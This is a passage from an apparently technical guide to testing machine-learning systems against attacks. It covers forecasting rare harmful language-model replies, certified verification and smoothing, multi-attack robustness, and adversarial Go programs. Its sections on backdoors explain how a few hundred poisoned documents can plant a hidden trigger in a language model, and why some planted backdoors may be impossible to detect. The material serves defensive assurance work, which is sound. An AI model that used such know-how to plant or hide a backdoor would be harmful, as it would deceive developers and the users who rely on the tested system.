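The two purposes also require different tests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers are likely to waste effort on adversarial inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in operation. This advice is sensible for preventing accidents, but an attacker may deliberately make an input that would never occur by chance.

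Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that the share of nearby inputs that fail usually matters more in practice than whether any of them fails. They point out that every real application accepts some risk and that perfect robustness is rarely achievable. Their argument works for random disturbances such as dirt on a lens, but a failure share of one in a billion may offer no protection against someone who can calculate which input fails.

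The term "worst-case" can also be misleading in this literature. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines operational data with partial prior knowledge and reports the most pessimistic prediction consistent with both. The pessimism concerns what engineers believed before testing, and the operational data are still not data about an attacker.

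### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a language model is to give a harmful reply. The model's output is partly random, so a request that it refused in the test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. They measure it for each test query and use the highest values to predict the risk of harmful replies across many more queries.

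Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that the score of *Q*(*n*) rises linearly with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful reply, but a tester who measured the elicitation probabilities would have had a clear warning.

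To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each query, they measured the probability that two Claude models from 2024, and the base models behind them, would give one specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

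The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

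A smaller and more realistic experiment sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would work more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance that at least one reply is harmful when a model answers each of *n* queries once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

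The chance of getting at least one harmful reply across many queries can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each independently have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

The forecasts are most useful for predicting how often ordinary use or unsophisticated misuse will cause harm. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may answer billions of queries a day. An optimised search, by contrast, may find failures too rare to occur in normal use and miss others because it gets stuck or searches the wrong kind of input. A developer can reasonably use both, but a low forecast does not show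 that an adaptive attack will fail.

### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate does not depend on which inputs the testers tried. For example, it can guarantee that no change of up to 2 grey levels per pixel will alter the label of a particular photograph. An exact method reports whether a harmful change exists within the limit. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no answer, which can happen even when the image is safe.

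Most current tools use bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each neuron can take when the input varies within the permitted region. Consider a tiny classifier with one input *x*, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1:

score = 1.5 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*)

The classifier answers "stop" if the score is positive. The simplest way to bound the score is to track the range of each neuron separately. Both neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), range from 0 to 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the classifier always answers "stop". The method allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which is impossible for any value of *x*.

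Linear bound propagation avoids this by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. In this range, max(0, *x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and max(0, −*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. The two limits add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and the answer is always "stop".

If the linear bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. For positive *x*, the second neuron is 0 and the first is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. The same reasoning works for negative *x*. With enough splitting, the method becomes exact for networks of this type. But splitting on *k* neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, so on larger problems the tool may run out of time.

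### What verification tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verification tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. For each problem in the competition, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

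The overall figure hides large differences, as α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of image classifiers show.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
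| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the tool solved all its problems. In some VGG16 problems the attacker could change only one pixel, whereas in the transformer problems the attacker could change every colour value by one level out of 255. Transformers also contain more complicated operations, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed those that a basic method could easily prove.

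The traffic-sign set covers three networks that use mostly two-valued numbers to save computing power. The best one labels 96% of ordinary German signs correctly. The competition tested each network on three photographs with five limits on how much each pixel could change, from 1 to 15, which made 45 problems. Tools had up to eight minutes per problem, and none proved robustness in any of them. Nine photographs are too few to estimate how often these classifiers fail, but the result shows that high accuracy on clean signs is weak evidence of accuracy on altered ones.

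Networks trained with verification in mind do better. The competition report gives results for several, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the network's label is correct and the tool proved that no permitted change alters it.

| Images and limit per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
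|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Since the tool settled every case that did not time out, the true robust accuracy of the 8-level network must be between 35.5% and 36.8%. An attack could not have given such a narrow range, because it gives only an upper bound. The trade-off is lower accuracy on unaltered images. The certifiable network labels 57.2% of them correctly, compared with 87.1% for Madry's model, which AutoAttack reduced to 44.0% under the same limit.

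Each certificate also applies to only one image, and the car's camera will record others. If a tool certified all 200 of the testers' photographs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of similar photographs that the tool could not certify. Applying the rule to certificates is better than applying it to failed attacks, because a certificate covers even the strongest attack within the limit. An attacker who can choose the place and time may still pick a scene unlike any of the 200.

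Certifying against stickers is harder. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels covers about 5% of a 32 by 32 image and can go in 676 positions. For each position, a tool would have to let every pixel in the patch take any colour, and such wide ranges make the bounds loose. Even then, the certificate would cover only digital patches, not the shadows, angles and blur of a real sticker.

For text, even defining the region is difficult. The competition's main language benchmark uses small classifiers that recognise, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verification tool checks a box that encloses the numbers for a set of rewordings. The certificate covers every point in the box, but another rewording might fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

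### Errors in the proofs

Verification tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

Organisers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may simply be better at these networks, but the benchmark excludes most images for which an attack succeeded, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could also have got a perfect score. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not reveal false proofs. Two other benchmarks include problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch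 them.

Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the classifier rounds every result, which can change the label very close to a decision boundary. A team that relies on a certificate should check it with a second tool and allow a small margin. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

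### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation depends on the details of the network. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large. The system adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

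*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability of the most common label among noisy copies, and *p*₂ is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

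With noise of 0.25, a top probability of 0.99 and a runner-up of 0.01, the certified radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. The proof works by finding the classifier whose top label would lose ground fastest as the image moves. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the direction of the attack. With two labels, a move of length *d* reduces the probability of the top label at most to

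Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ)

In this example, a move of 0.5 can reduce the label's probability from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority, but a move of 0.6 can reduce it to 47%, so the label may change. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, so a better guarantee requires more information about the classifier.

A radius of 0.58 is small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 2 levels out of 255 moves the image by 0.43, which is inside the radius, but changing them by 3 levels moves it by 0.65, which is outside. A patch that changes 5% of the values by half the pixel range moves the image by √154 × 0.5, or about 6.2, more than ten times the certified radius. To certify that distance with the same probabilities, the system would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.7, well over twice the difference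 between black and white, which would make the sign unrecognisable.

Testers estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the rule of three applies here too. If all 3,000 noisy copies get the label "stop", testers can claim only that *p*₁ is at least 99.9%, which gives a radius of 0.77. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to 1.13. The certificate holds only at the chosen confidence level.

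The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so to be covered, a car has to classify many noisy copies of every image instead of classifying each image once without noise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a tampered model misbehave, although the model behaves normally without it. The attacker plants it during training, so the tester has to find something deliberately hidden. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years, and each extra token in the trigger multiplies that time by 50,000.

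Optimised search works by following small improvements, but getting closer to a backdoor's trigger may produce no improvement to follow. A certificate doesn't help either, because it covers only inputs close to a known one, and a sentence containing the trigger may be far from any known input.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much data an attacker needs to poison. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

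With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned text was 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not succeed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in experiments that fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

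In other experiments, the models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who came close to finding it would usually have had no warning.

The experiments are limited evidence about current systems because the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, so a developer can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor.

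### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest supplier can do more than someone who only adds documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly make the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

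The paper proves two main results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first holds for any model, if the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. In simplified form, the supplier adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the small details of the input, and the answer flips if the signature is there. Without the secret key, no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original, because the tester would have to forge a signature to find one.

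The second result holds even if the bank has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. The supplier runs the normal training program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. Telling the tampered numbers from genuine ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The result does not cover the deep networks that cars and chatbots use, so it is still unknown whether anyone could hide a backdoor this well in them.

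The result also limits what certificates can do. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if a robust training method has an undetectable backdoor, the honestly trained model has a backdoored counterpart that looks the same but has an adversarial version of every input. A reliable verification tool cannot certify the backdoored model. It therefore cannot certify the honest model within a feasible time either, because doing so would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

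*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison labelled data has much less power. The backdoor works only if the model learns a rule for recognising triggers from the poisoned examples. A defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can run the same training, and so can learn any rule that the model can learn.

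Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. For the rule whose key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance for the rule that was equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem.

The two theorems are compatible because they assume different attackers. Goldwasser's supplier controls the weights or the random numbers, whereas Kaneko's attacker controls only the labels. Kaneko's defender also starts with examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. Reconstructing the rule from these examples is a different task from discovering that a backdoor exists, and a tester with no examples still faces 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities.

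### What trigger detection can achieve

Trigger-inversion methods try to recover a trigger from the model itself. For a traffic-sign classifier, a tester can search for one small pattern that makes the model classify many different signs as "speed limit 80", then repeat the search for every other label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, somebody may have planted a trigger for it. Neural Cleanse, an early tool, works this way. Other methods generate candidate triggers or analyse the activity inside the network.

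These methods can recover some triggers. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing inversion method supplied the labels the defender needed, and these were good enough to reconstruct rules of up to moderate complexity. More complex rules required more examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also take existing statistical methods for finding poisoned data as evidence that simple poisoning probably leaves detectable traces. They add that these methods will fail against their own constructions unless the methods can solve the underlying cryptographic problem.

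A tester can measure a detection method by planting backdoors in copies of the model and counting how many the method finds. If it finds all 60 of 60 planted backdoors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of similar backdoors that it misses. The limit does not apply to backdoors with a different kind of trigger, such as a writing style instead of a phrase. It also does not give the probability that the real model is clean, which also depends on who had the opportunity to tamper with it.

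Trying to remove a backdoor without finding it has similar limits. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors built on signatures can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how much the attacker changes the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

### Evidence about data and model origin

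If testing cannot show that a trigger is absent, a developer needs evidence that nobody had the chance to plant one. Reading a sample of the training data isn't enough. If reviewers read a random 0.01% of the documents, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents. Reading 1% would raise the chance to 92%, but for the largest model in Souly's experiments that means reading 2.6 billion tokens.

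The developer of the traffic-sign classifier can record who took each batch of photographs, who labelled them, and who could change them afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint of each file shows whether anyone has altered it since the developer received it. Similar records for the training program, its settings and its random numbers let another team repeat the training. A fingerprint of the finished weights shows whether the car is running the model that the testers examined.

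The random numbers belong in the record because, as Goldwasser's second theorem shows, a supplier could plant a backdoor through them even while using the right data and the right program. To prevent this, the customer can provide the random numbers, or several independent parties can generate them together so that no single party controls the result. The supplier can then prove mathematically that it ran the training correctly. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also work only when the customer has specified the training method, not when the supplier provides the expertise as well.

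Records of origin show who handled the data, but they can't show that it was harmless to begin with. If photographs were poisoned before they arrived, a fingerprint taken on arrival will still match. When a company takes and labels its own photographs, it can investigate the few people who had access. A language model's training data may come from millions of web pages by unknown authors, and the developer can usually vouch only for what happened to the data after it was collected.

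## Attacks missing from the list

A coverage model can include only attacks that someone has thought of. Hidden triggers are an extreme case, but new ways of altering an ordinary input also keep appearing. Leaving out a class of attacks can only make the worst-case result look better, so testers need to know how far resistance to listed attacks extends to unlisted ones, and whether they can estimate how much is missing.

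### Attacks the defender knows and attacks that can occur

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) uses two sets to describe the problem. One contains every attack that can occur when the model is in use. The other, the knowledge set, contains the attacks developers take into account when they build the model. Developers have full knowledge if the sets are the same, partial knowledge if they overlap, and no knowledge if they share no attacks. For example, developers who train a sign classifier to resist only small pixel changes have partial knowledge if attackers use both pixel changes and stickers, and no knowledge if attackers use only stickers.

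If the testers use the same list of attacks as the developers, they measure robustness under full knowledge, which is the most favourable case. To measure the other cases, Dai and colleagues compared each model with specialists:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy under an attack) / (accuracy of a model trained against that attack)

One study tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The attacks included colour shifts and small movements of pixels as well as the usual pixel-value changes. No model had been trained against all of the attacks, and the model with the best average result had been trained against about 9% of them.

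The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a ratio of 3.30 means that the model got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack. It may be impossible for one model to match every specialist, but this result is still a failure, because guessing at random among ten labels would get 10%.

The average ratio was also a poor guide to the worst case. The three models with the best worst-case ratios ranked only fourth to sixth by average ratio. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio.

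These results date from 2023. The MultiRobustBench website still describes the same nine attacks at 20 strengths, and only on CIFAR-10. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained classifiers against 21 attacks, choosing each step's attack by how much it had recently helped. The classifiers' average ratios on the benchmark ranged from 51.89 to 61.87 across four network designs. They beat the leaderboard's model on one design and fell slightly short on the other three, though two of those took less than a quarter of the computing. The comparison did not include worst-case ratios. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks first among five research gaps.

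### Robustness to an attack left out of training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a set of image attacks for testing models on attacks absent from their training. They created four of the attacks themselves, and found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks. (A later version of the paper lists Kaufmann as first author.)

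In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested models against eight ImageNet-UA attacks and four others. One model, trained only against small pixel changes with a limit on their overall size, correctly classified 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 70% under the attack it had trained against. Its accuracy under the other 11 attacks ranged from 80% down to 0.8%, with the lowest result under StAdv, which moves pixels slightly out of position.

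The effect of forgetting an attack depends on which one is missing. Testers who forgot StAdv would have reported a worst-case accuracy of 15%, whereas forgetting any one of the other 11 attacks would have left that figure at 0.8%. An attacker who could choose the most effective of the 12 for each image would have reduced the model's accuracy to 0.1%.

Dai and colleagues also found a way to make robustness carry over better. During training, they penalised the model if an attack moved its raw scores far from those for the unaltered image. They justified this with a bound on the difference between the model's average losses under two attacks, which in simplified form is

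*L*₁ − *L*₂ ≤ *M* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂) + *c*

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ measure how far each attack can move the raw scores, *M* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores, and *c* allows for sampling error. The penalty reduces the distance for the known attack, but the bound also contains the distance for the unknown attack, which can't be measured until someone discovers that attack. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some protection but doesn't guarantee how much.

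In practice the protection was sometimes large. In a test with four attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv, which the model had never trained against, from 2% to 48%. Accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of the four attacks rose from 1% to 31%. Training took twice as long, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by about two percentage points. In the test with 12 attacks, however, the best of ten models, which used a different penalty, kept only 8% accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of the 12 attacks.

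### Go programs trained against known attacks

The image experiments used existing attacks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a search for a new attack after the defender had finished training. The defender was *KataGo*, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human. The attacking program beat it in more than 97% of games, after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker plays poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe from capture.

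*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already started to include cyclic positions in the program's training games. For the second, the researchers trained another version of KataGo over nine rounds, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

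| Defended program | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, with an elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, with a small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
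| Vision transformer | Cyclic, adapted to this program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search steps make a Go program stronger, and 64 per move were enough for the December 2023 version to play at a superhuman level. Training the gift attacker took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat. Of the two attacks on the program with nine rounds of training, the elongated ring took under 5% as much computation as training that program, and the other took 26%.

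Only the gift attack was new in kind. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The others were variants of the cyclic attack, which the defenders knew about. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, so a team that retested it with those attackers would have recorded the cyclic attack as solved. The weakness survived because the defence did not work against all the variants in a listed class, even though human players find the differences between them subtle.

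The defences did make attacks harder. Training the elongated-ring attacker took about 1,400 days of computing on one graphics processor, and its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps. The attackers could also query the defender's network freely, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. They suggested that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but nobody has shown how large the collection must be.

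### Holding out classes and comparing teams

A team can measure how well a defence copes with unfamiliar attacks by keeping some classes of attack secret from the defence's developers. For the traffic sign, the developers might work with stickers and altered camera feeds while a separate group prepares attacks with projected light and runs them only after the developers have finished. The group should withhold a whole class rather than just some examples from it, because new stickers may closely resemble the ones the developers used.

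A held-out class can be used this way only once, since the developers will take the result into account in the next version. It is also a known attack, and an unknown one may be less similar to the rest of the list. One or two held-out classes are also a small sample. In the 12-attack experiment, holding out the "glitch" attack would have given a measured accuracy of 80%, and holding out StAdv would have given less than 1%.

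Comparing what two independent teams find gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of attack both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (kinds found by team A × kinds found by team B) / (kinds found by both)

Suppose team A finds 12 kinds of successful attack, team B finds 10, and six are the same. Team B found half of team A's kinds. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, the total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are missing.

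This estimate works only if the teams search independently and every kind of attack is about equally easy to find. Two teams that have read the same papers will probably find the same attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Attacks that are hard for every team to find also make it too low, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

### The Good-Turing estimate

A single team can use the number of kinds of attack it has seen exactly once. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, gives a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for the chance that the next animal in a sample will belong to a new species. Applied to attacks, it is

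chance that the next successful attack is a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of successful attacks so far, and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that occurred once. If 10 of 200 successful attacks are of kinds seen once, the chance is about 5%. This is because an attack picked at random from the 200 has a 5% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

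The estimate is a share of successful attempts, not of all attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed, about one attempt in 1,000 will reveal a new kind of attack. Like a coverage percentage, the estimate also depends on how finely the team divides attacks into kinds.

Software testers use the same formula in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. *STADS* (2018) gives an example in which the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new behaviour was seven in a million after 12 hours and less than one in a million after a day. If no input has yet crashed the program, a crash would be new behaviour, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

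Related formulas estimate how many kinds remain unseen. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to evaluate 12 of them. One, Chao2, uses the number of kinds that appeared in exactly one testing session (*f*₁) and the number that appeared in exactly two (*f*₂). In simplified form, it estimates that at least *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) kinds are still unseen. If ten kinds appeared in exactly one session and five in exactly two, the estimate is 100/10, or at least ten unseen kinds.

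Such estimates are difficult to check because nobody knows the true total for a large program. Liyanage and colleagues proposed generating artificial programs for which the total is known. For real programs, they proposed changing the length of a session, for example from 15 minutes to an hour, which should make little difference to a reliable estimate. Adversarial testers can do the same by grouping their results first by day and then by week. If the estimate changes a lot, it is unreliable, but it could still be wrong even if it barely changes.

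### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same search as the earlier ones. That is reasonable for a fuzzer that generates every input at random, but many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and build further inputs from them. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as the search goes on, and the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied this "adaptive bias" in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

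Böhme and colleagues developed new estimators that account for adaptive bias. These are for a fuzzer that gradually improves at one task, whereas an attacker can switch to a different method altogether. Attackers have a reason to switch once a developer blocks the most common kinds of attack, so kinds that were rare in testing may become common in use. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the estimate applies only to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency.

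The way testers search can also distort the estimate. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat whatever works. If all 200 of their successes use the same four tricks, no kind occurs only once and the estimate is zero. It may correctly predict that this attacker's next success will be familiar, but it can't predict what a different attacker will find. If a search instead works through a list of techniques and stops after one success with each, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100%. The formula is therefore most useful for deciding when a particular search is no longer productive. A high value is a good reason to continue, but a low value may only mean that it is time to try another method.

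### Is a second model a useful safeguard?

Developers can add a second model in the hope that an unlisted attack will not fool both. If an attack fools each model 10% of the time, it fools both 1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when the same inputs fool both.

The Go experiments suggest that a different design is not enough to make failures independent. Without further training, the original attacker also worked against other Go programs, including the vision transformer, against which it won 2.5% of its games at 512 search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the shared cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself.

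Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared weaknesses in groups of language models. They define

systemic robustness = (smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the models) / (number of models)

If two attacks are enough to break all eight models in a group, the value is 2/8, or 0.25. Finding the smallest number of attacks exactly is usually infeasible, so the researchers search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This can overestimate the number of attacks needed, so the models may be more vulnerable than the value indicates.

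The researchers were particularly interested in distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They trained groups of models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a group.

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs as well |
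|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a group of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Testing each model separately would have missed much of the systemic decline, though part of it may reflect weaker individual models.

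These averages do not show how any particular pair of models would perform. If a system acts only when two models agree, an attacker has to find a single input that fools both, so testers should search for such inputs by optimising the attack against both models together. A second traffic-sign classifier that learned from the first one's labels may well share its weaknesses. A map is a more promising safeguard against stickers and projected light, because neither can change the map's record of the junction.

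### How much a broad list supports

One view is that a broad list gives partial protection against new attacks. The increase from 2% to 48% under StAdv supports this, since that model had trained against only one other attack. In Go, training on cyclic positions made the attack harder, although the best new attacker still won more than half its games against the May 2024 version. Wang and colleagues, working with 21 image attacks, found that average robustness rose steadily as they added more kinds of attack to the training.

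That last result is weaker support than it seems, because robustness to some groups of attacks improved mainly when those attacks were added to the training. Learning to resist one attack can also reduce robustness to another. When the same researchers trained a model on one attack at a time, the losses across all the attacks they measured outweighed the gains. Training against small pixel changes helped with most other attacks, but training against most other attacks reduced the model's robustness to small pixel changes.

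Testing against a list of attacks cannot show that no attack will succeed, because one missing class can reduce accuracy almost to zero and an attacker has every reason to look for it. Broad testing still provides some information about new attacks, since good results on several held-out attack classes are evidence about similar classes. A defence that makes attacks harder will also stop some attackers. Against an attacker with the time and skill to search, it is safer to assume that an unlisted attack exists and to plan for its discovery.

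Dai and colleagues build this assumption into their later version of the knowledge set, which grows as defenders learn about new attacks. After each discovery, the developer accepts weaker performance for a limited period and must restore it by the end. In their experiments, further training on each new attack took 1.6 to 3.1 hours, while training a new model on all four attacks took 13 to 61 hours.

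However, the quick repairs weakened earlier defences. Training on StAdv reduced accuracy under the original pixel attack from 70% to 45%, and training on the next attack reduced accuracy under StAdv from 55% to 11%. The penalty on changes in raw scores reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. After any such repair, a team has to retest the new model on the old attack classes before counting them as covered.

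## Building the coverage argument in an assurance case

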